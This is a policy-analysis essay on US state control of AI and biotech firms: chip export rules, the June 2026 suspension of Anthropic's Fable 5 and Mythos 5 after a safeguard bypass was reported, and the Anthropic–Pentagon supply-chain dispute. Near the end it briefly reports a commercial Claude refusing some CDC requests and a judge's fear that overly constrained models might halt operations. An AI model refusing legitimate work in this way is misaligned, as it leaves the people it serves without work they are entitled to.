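Scientists had far less influence over this rule than over the 1976 guidelines. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre in Minnesota, reports in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the main American society of microbiologists objected that the broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Even some scientists who wanted tighter rules feared that the vague wording would cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed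 Reviews* (2026).

But the ban does not bind a company that takes no federal money. The U.S. government says in a footnote that stopping all such research would take a new law. For now, it strongly encourages privately funded laboratories to adopt similar oversight and warns that those that don't may find it harder to get federal money later.

The rules on synthetic DNA have the same gap, although there the companies themselves moved first. In 2002 scientists built a poliovirus from chemicals. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, describe how private groups then developed software for checking orders for dangerous sequences, which DNA suppliers could use voluntarily. In November 2026 the White House announced that everyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy DNA from certified suppliers that screen their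 orders. The rule takes full effect in October 2027. Privately funded buyers remain free to go elsewhere, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, points out in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

Major American DNA suppliers have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market. They have a commercial reason, since suppliers that pay for screening must compete with others that skip it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum to security concerns in both parties, industry support and several incidents, and warns that companies could capture the regulator. In February 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a broader biosecurity bill. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*,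 trace the bill partly to the recommendations of a national security commission. Leung's model treats legislation as a constraint on companies and doesn't account for companies that ask for it.

### The tally across the cases

Four of the entries in Leung's summary tables bear directly on companies:

| | Satellites | Biotechnology | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| State increasingly tried to stop companies spreading the technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
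| Law became a tighter constraint on companies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public concern became a growing constraint on companies | No | No | Yes |
| Companies faced growing backlash for selling to the state | No | No | Yes |

The "no" for satellites in the second row is odd, given how severe the 1999 export rule was. Leung attributes it to the large body of aviation law that already applied to the industry. Another analyst could reasonably have written "yes", which would make the record on legal constraints three out of three.

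The table supports the part of the argument about rivalry much better than the part about public concern, although the threat in biotechnology was mostly terrorism, not a rival state. The government tried to limit the spread of the technology in every case, whether or not the public cared. Public concern constrained companies only in encryption, where it worked against the state because customers feared surveillance. This is the opposite of what we would expect if public concern helped draw companies into security work.

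Voters can also put pressure on the government, which the last two rows do not capture. Leung finds that public concern increasingly constrained the state in both biotechnology and encryption. She also points out that most biotechnology companies do not sell directly to consumers, which makes them harder to shame. In 2004, Congress set aside $5.6 billion for medicines against biological attack through Project BioShield, and the companies that sold them met little protest.

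Including nuclear power would have added a case in which public concern constrained companies. It also offers an example of backlash over sales to the state. From 1986 to 1993, an American campaign group ran a consumer boycott of General Electric, which made both light bulbs and parts for nuclear weapons. With this case added, public concern constrains companies in two cases out of four, still a weaker record than that of security.

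The nuclear case is more useful for showing when public fear has an effect. A reactor stands in a known place, and its owner needs a federal licence, a public hearing and, since Three Mile Island, an evacuation plan. Opponents could delay a project at each of these steps, and delays were ruinously expensive. Cambridge's residents had similar power over Harvard and MIT because the laboratories were in their city. People who fear a privately funded gene laboratory somewhere else have no hearing to attend. Nuclear power is also close to the most favourable case for the claim that public concern shapes what companies do, since few technologies have frightened people as much, but even there cost and weak demand did much of the damage to the industry. AI developers are currently more like the gene laboratory than the reactor. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has passed no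 law giving an agency broad authority over AI, so opponents of a new model have no federal licence to contest.

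## Limits on selling AI chips and models abroad

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, although Congress has not required AI developers to get one before they release a model. Leung predicted such export controls in 2019. Her forecast relies on the government putting security ahead of sales, but the government has changed its position on that several times.

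### From a list of techniques to a limit on chips

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the executive branch to identify emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security and to control their export. That November, the Commerce Department published a list of candidates that included neural networks, speech recognition and computer vision, which researchers were publishing openly and students were learning from textbooks. In January 2020 the department restricted exports of one narrow kind of AI software, used to analyse satellite and aerial images automatically, but no general control on AI techniques followed.

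The large step came on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, began to require a licence for selling advanced AI chips to China, with a presumption of refusal. It also restricted the machines for making such chips. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* describes one aim as strangling the Chinese AI and supercomputing industries. Earlier controls had mostly targeted military buyers, but American officials concluded that they could not restrict China's army without restricting everyone else there, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to give the armed forces the best commercial AI. The rule was aimed at China, unlike Congress's 1999 satellite rule, which also applied to allies.

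No accident or scandal led to the 2022 controls. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the following month, so few voters can have had a view on AI chips at the time. The controls fit Leung's argument about rivalry, but not her expectation that a frightening public event usually comes before tighter rules.

Chips are easier to control than software because few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of those. TSMC uses American tools, so its chips fall under American rules. Officials can also count and inspect the thousands of chips a developer needs, while model weights are harder to track because they are a file that can be copied. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

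### What the thresholds measure

In 2022, BIS defined an advanced chip by two measures, and its rule covered only chips that reached the limit on both. The first, now called total processing performance, multiplies a chip's speed (in trillions of operations per second) by the number of bits in each number it works on. The limit was 4,800. The second was how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips, which matters because developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips. The limit was 600 gigabytes per second.

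Nvidia responded by making chips for China with slower chip-to-chip links. One of them, the H800, calculated as fast as the best chip Nvidia then sold anywhere. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults BIS for treating link speed as a chokepoint when manufacturers could easily get around the limit, for example by selling chips with "configurable" speeds. BIS had also underestimated how far a developer could get by using more of the weaker chips.

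Access Partnership's *Access Alert* describes how BIS dropped link speed as a test in October 2023. A score of 4,800 was now enough to restrict a chip. BIS also began testing lower-scoring chips for performance density, the score divided by the area of silicon, so that companies could not avoid the rule by splitting a powerful chip into several small ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about half the limit but had very fast memory, so it was poor for training models but good for running finished ones.

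| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, and again from July 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licences available case by case from January 2026 |

Engineers can design products to fit any fixed threshold, and each time BIS learned how well they had done so only after the product was on sale. Rhodium Group called the 2023 rules a big bet that industry and partner countries would eventually stop resisting. In December 2024, BIS added another 140 companies and institutions to the Entity List and offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted similar controls, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

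### A worldwide rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a worldwide export rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Close allies could buy chips freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes could not, and most other countries could buy only limited numbers. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted security conditions.

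The rule also created the first export category for model weights. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights. A company might therefore need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but would not need one to publish them for everyone.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Its official reason was that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Partner governments and the industry had also protested. The weights category therefore never had any practical effect, although it remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

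The withdrawal also made it possible for Chinese companies to obtain restricted chips for use outside China for about a year, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. It is unclear how many they bought. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that they needed a licence for any buyer with a Chinese parent company, wherever the buyer was. BIS maintained that this requirement was older than the 2025 rule and had applied all along.

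### Licensed sales for a share of the money

The Trump administration first tightened the limits on sales to China, halting sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts how the administration reversed itself three months after the halt. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who argued that China's dependence on American chips would serve the United States better than a ban. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Security experts, including officials from the first Trump administration, called the sales "a strategic misstep".

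In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these chip sales to China. The government has probably collected little, because a remark by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offended Beijing, which told Chinese companies not to buy the chips.

President Trump then allowed sales of the H200, whose processing score is more than six times the H20's, in return for the government receiving a 25% share of the sales. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for such chips with case-by-case review. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, an exporter had to certify that American customers had enough supply, have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, and check who would use them, including remote users. Nvidia shipped the chips through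 the United States, where the government charged a 25% tariff on them. The chips probably took this route because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

People in the department reportedly disagreed about how fast to approve sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to move faster. Yet in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The delay was largely on the Chinese side. James (2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

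Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the following quarter and then stopped, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If the tariff applied to the full price, the government received about $600 million, which is little in return for such a large concession.

### Smuggling, rented chips and Chinese progress

Estimates of smuggling are rough. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Phenomenal World refers to a black market worth $1 billion. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, which for years was often legal. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* gives the example of iFlytek, a blacklisted speech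 recognition company that rented access to Nvidia chips through third parties.

By November 2026, every leading Chinese AI model showed signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Blackwell chips are newer than the H200, and Nvidia may not sell them to China. An export lawyer Technopolis News consulted thought the training might have happened in data centres outside China. These signs of Blackwell training are the best evidence that Chinese developers can use restricted chips despite the controls. They also suggest that Chinese chips were not yet good enough to replace American ones for training, even though James found domestic chips taking over the Chinese market.

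Chinese companies have still made a lot of progress under the controls. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, well past the 14/16-nanometre limit the controls were meant to enforce. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a model roughly competitive with OpenAI's, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Phenomenal World describes a "catch-22": the ban was pointless if DeepSeek did without the best American chips, and ineffective if it bought them illegally through Singapore, as a House committee concluded.

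I don't think this follows, and the reason is in DeepSeek's own papers.

DeepSeek reported training the model behind R1 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Measuring the effect of export controls would require knowing what Chinese companies would have built if they could buy any chip, which nobody can observe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* predicts that the H200 sales will help Chinese developers build better frontier models, which suggests that limited access to chips still holds them back.

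### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to limit rented access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence for such chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centres linked to work as one count together. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

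The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. It largely exempts American companies operating in those countries. It removes most of the January 2025 rule, including the category for model weights.

Huang left Nvidia in a scandal the week before this rule, partly because of personal ties to the head of a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips, according to Technopolis News. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, had sold Chinese companies remote access. This sequence of a scandal followed by a rule resembles the satellite affair of 1998, and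 fits Leung's model much better than the 2022 controls do.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that a backlog of orders for newer chips would make up for the loss. Both may be right, since a company with more orders than it can fill can replace lost sales with sales to other customers, whereas the satellite makers of 1999 had no such backlog.

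As of early December 2026, the government restricts sales and some rentals of advanced chips. Licences to sell the H200 are still possible in principle, but Nvidia has stopped those sales. Model weights have no export category of their own. No standing rule limits foreigners' access to American models over the internet, but the government limited access to two of these models for 18 days in June.

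### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards against such uses, but limited Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defending their own systems. The American and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

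At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model inside or outside the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

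The government gave more than one reason. The letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power, prompted the order by reporting that they had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it had refused. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes Sacks as saying that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable.

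Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It described the bypass as narrow and the flaws it had uncovered as minor, and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. After further tests, it reported that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws. If so, China already had everything the order withheld. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

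Lutnick restored access in stages. In a letter on 26 June, he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", including their foreign staff, and to its own foreign employees. The letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day.

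In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quicker warnings about misuse, and computing power for testing. Some of this extended work it was already doing, so not all of it was a concession.

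### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One was the 2018 Act's section on emerging technologies, which allows interim controls and was also the basis for the November 2018 notice. The other was a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence where there is a risk of military intelligence use in certain countries. BIS had often sent such "is informed" letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found the method familiar but its breadth unprecedented.

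The main legal weakness is that a customer who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet does not count as exporting it. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS has not treated potential access alone as a release of technology.

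The government has two plausible replies. Access to a model may leak some of the technology, because a rival can query the model many thousands of times and train its own on the answers, a method called distillation. Rozenshtein also suggests that some answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, could be controlled technology. But the letter covered the models as a whole rather than particular answers, and it applied to all foreigners, although the regulation it cited concerns a short list of countries.

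The order had a firmer basis when applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers, because some of them handle the model weights directly and the deemed-export rule covers that. But applying it to them also made the least sense, since it could have shut out the people needed to fix the fault.

In a letter on 18 June, House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left the court little time to rule.

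The order formally restricted transfers, but it worked more like a rule on the company's conduct, since the company changed its product to get the order lifted. The encryption controls of the 1990s had a similar effect at home, though it took years. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that a developer now needs the government's permission to release a frontier model.

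Hostility to Anthropic may also explain the order, since the company was already in court with the administration over military use of its models, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. However, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first. Since this was a request rather than an order, the government's bad relations with Anthropic may have affected how it sought limits more than whether it wanted them.

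### One state interest or several

Leung was right about the use of export controls. Hardly any applied specifically to AI in 2019, but they now cover chips, the machines that make them and some remote use. The hardware controls have lasted through two administrations, while the government never enforced its category for model weights and kept its order on access for less than three weeks. Companies resisted by redesigning products and lobbying, as Leung expected. She also forecast that companies would be increasingly constrained, but Nvidia's lobbying worked better than that forecast would suggest.

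It is harder to say whether a consistent state interest lies behind this. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". The relaxations for China covered older or weaker chips, while Blackwell sales remained blocked. The dispute could also be about how to pursue the same interest, since Ding and Dafoe showed that a state can have reasons both to withhold a strategic product and to sell it. Keeping Chinese developers dependent on second-best American chips is a coherent way to compete, and Beijing seems to have taken it seriously, because it turned away most of the chips.

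The revenue share is hard to explain on security grounds. Giving the US Treasury a quarter of the price does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese army, and if the sales were already safe, there was no security reason to charge for them. Bargaining also mattered. The H20 decision came while the United States was seeking a trade deal with China, which could cut off rare earths that American industry and weapons makers need. Officials were also divided. In its announcement of the November rule, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation.

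In Leung's model the state has fixed goals, but here the policy seems to have depended on which officials and executives had persuaded the President. Anyone who counts both the ban and the sales as serving the national interest has a theory that no chip policy could contradict. The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that rivalry has kept the best American chips from China under both parties, while the treatment of the second best has depended on money and diplomacy. By that standard, the sales of 2025 and 2026 are evidence against Leung's expectation that security would take priority. The later tightening supports that expectation only partly, because it took a scandal to bring it about.

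## Bringing AI companies into defence work

Leung expected governments to draw AI companies into defence work as well as to limit their exports. She also expected less visible contractors to sell to the armed forces and some famous companies to refuse on ethical grounds. By the autumn of 2026 the Pentagon was running models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. It was also in court with Anthropic, which had been supplying defence agencies since 2024 but would not accept the Pentagon's new terms.

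### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software that could pick out vehicles, buildings and people in the footage. Google joined that September as a subcontractor, and most of its staff learned of the work only in early 2018. Managers told them the contract was worth $9 million, but internal emails obtained by reporters gave an initial value of $15 million and showed that executives hoped the work would eventually bring in as much as $250 million a year.

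More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen people resigned. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that the military could easily use the software to help with both once it had been delivered.

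On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A week later Google published AI principles in which it pledged not to build weapons or surveillance tools that violated international norms. It said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. In October Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary security certifications. Amazon and Microsoft stayed in the bidding.

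After Google withdrew from Maven, Palantir, a data analysis company with a long history of intelligence work, became the main contractor. In 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors to help officers find targets. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Google returned to large defence contracts in December 2022, when the Pentagon chose it, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud computing work worth up to $9 billion.

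### From bans to exceptions

Developers of large language models began with rules against military use, but four of the best-known relaxed theirs between January 2024 and February 2025.

| Company | Earlier rule | Change | Defence deals that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" uses | January 2024: dropped this ban but kept one on developing weapons | Partnership with Anduril, December 2024; Pentagon contract of up to $200 million, June 2025 |
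| Anthropic | One policy for all users, with no exception for intelligence work | June 2024: exceptions for selected government agencies | Partnership with Palantir and Amazon, November 2024; Pentagon contract of up to $200 million, July 2025 |
| Meta | No military use of its Llama models | November 2024: exception for US agencies and their contractors | Partnership with Anduril on headsets for soldiers, May 2025 |
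| Google | No weapons, and no surveillance that violated international norms | February 2025: dropped both pledges | Pentagon contract of up to $200 million, July 2025 |

xAI, which had made no comparable pledge, received a contract of the same size in July 2025. The combined limit for the four contracts was therefore $800 million, though a limit is not a promise to spend the money.

These changes had a larger effect in practice than their wording suggested. OpenAI still bars customers from using its models to develop weapons, but its work with Anduril, which it called defensive, was meant to improve systems that detect and bring down hostile drones. Someone who had relied on the old wording would probably not have expected this work.

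Before its later fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic had gone further into secret military work than any of its rivals, and it had loosened its rules in stages. Its exceptions of June 2024 allowed selected agencies to analyse foreign intelligence but still ruled out malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By then Anthropic also had a Top Secret clearance for its facilities, after 18 months of vetting. Its model Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, as Vincent notes in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026).

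### Why the companies changed their minds

The Pentagon's direct payments are too small to explain much of why AI companies take defence work. Anthropic's contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about an eighth of 1% of its current annual revenue. Its revenue was far smaller in 2025, but even then most of it came from businesses. The indirect revenue matters more. Anthropic told the court that a ban on doing business with defence contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, because companies that supply the military also buy AI for their own work. A security clearance and a Pentagon contract also make a developer easier for a bank or a hospital to trust.

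Some companies gave rivalry with China as their reason. When Google dropped its pledges, two of its senior executives described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Meta made its exception three days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an older Llama model for military use. Such statements are weak evidence of motive, since a company that wanted contracts would also have reason to sound patriotic. But Meta did have a real problem, because its ban restricted the US armed forces and their suppliers, who obeyed it, while the Chinese army could use the published weights and ignore the licence.

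The war in Ukraine probably made defence work more respectable among engineers and investors. Ukraine's army relied on SpaceX's satellite internet and on cheap drones, and Palantir supplied it with software. But the war explains the timing of AI companies' moves into defence less well. Google was already pursuing the Pentagon's cloud contract in late 2021, before the full-scale invasion, and OpenAI kept its ban on military use for almost two years after the invasion.

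Political pressure also came too late to explain the first rule changes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta changed their rules under President Biden, who encouraged them. In October 2024, he directed national security agencies to adopt frontier models more quickly. Google changed its rules two weeks after President Trump took office, so it may have acted partly to please the new administration.

The products had changed as well. In 2018 Google was supplying image recognition for drone footage, and everyone involved knew roughly what it was for. An army can use a language model to summarise medical records, translate a manual, write software or choose targets. A ban on all military use therefore rules out many uses that few people object to. OpenAI made a version of this argument when it dropped its own ban, at a time when it already wanted to work with the Pentagon's research agency on securing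 software against attack. Language models fit Leung's category of a strategic general purpose technology, and their generality made a blanket refusal harder to justify.

The causes reinforced each other, and we can't tell from the public record exactly how much each contributed. Competition between the companies probably mattered more than any of them has officially acknowledged. Once OpenAI had opened the market, a rival that stayed out would be leaving an enormous customer to it.

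### The two uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new portal that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention.

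Anthropic had different reasons for the two bans. It thought surveillance law was out of date. Much information about Americans is legally available in scattered pieces, and an AI system can assemble it into detailed profiles of millions of people, which was impractical when existing laws were written. A promise to act lawfully would not prevent that. Anthropic objected to the weapons use because it did not think Claude was reliable enough yet to do the job safely, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found these limits unacceptable.

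The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February 2026 that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, Anthropic's bans would have barely restricted what the department wanted to do, and the two sides were fighting mainly about who should set such limits.

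The Pentagon has a good argument. Voters can remove a government that misuses AI but not a company's executives, and an officer in the middle of an operation should not have to wonder whether a supplier approves. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, warns of operational uncertainty when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later testified that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception.

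Anthropic replied that it had no such control. Its limits were promises in a contract. The company could not see the department's prompts, and it had no technical means of enforcing the limits or switching off a deployed model. It also accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. It claimed the right to decline to sell a product for uses the product could not safely serve, as suppliers of other dangerous goods do. But the Pentagon could fairly answer that a supplier of jet engines does not usually decide which wars the jets may fight in.

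### Threats, then a designation

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

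He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its affiliates and other agencies. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how a product could be both too dangerous to use and too important to do without. The threats make more sense as pressure on the company than as assessments of the same risk.

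Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though departments that relied on it had up to six months to do so. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Michael wrote a four-page justification for the designation, dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, writing that "we are very close here".

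OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post. According to the extracts it published, the department could use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. The agreement barred the models from directing autonomous weapons wherever law or policy requires human control and, once amended, also ruled out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. These limits resemble Anthropic's two, but the one on weapons depends on rules that the department can partly rewrite. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff that soon leaked.

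### One dispute in two courts

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. It filed both cases on 9 March.

The first law, from 2010, lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive information systems where an adversary may sabotage or subvert those systems. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the challenges to the designation under this law, the President's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She provisionally blocked all three on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

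Lin sharply criticised the government's evidence. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Once it became clear that the company cannot access a model after delivering it, the government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future update. But Anthropic has to train a replacement for Claude rather than patch it like ordinary software, and the department tests the replacement before use. The government also conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them. She also found that the law did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

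The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review a designation under it. In April, that court refused to suspend the designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military supply while the United States was at war with Iran.

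At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1, with Henderson dissenting. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for regarding continued use of Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who warned that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause important operations to fail.

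Katsas's worry has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. However, the Pentagon had a version built for national security work, whose monitoring could not intervene, and the record before Lin contained no similar complaint from the military. An unexpected refusal is also a defect that a customer can test for or avoid by buying elsewhere, and Lin agreed that the department could choose any supplier. The department therefore had a strong case for replacing Claude but a weak one for treating its maker as a potential saboteur. The appeals court upheld a finding that does not clearly distinguish between the two.

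The September ruling didn't overturn Lin's, because the two concern different laws. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A week later, 17 former officials from Republican and Democratic administrations, including two former national security advisers, supported the request and warned of a threat to all defence contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

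### Replacing Claude

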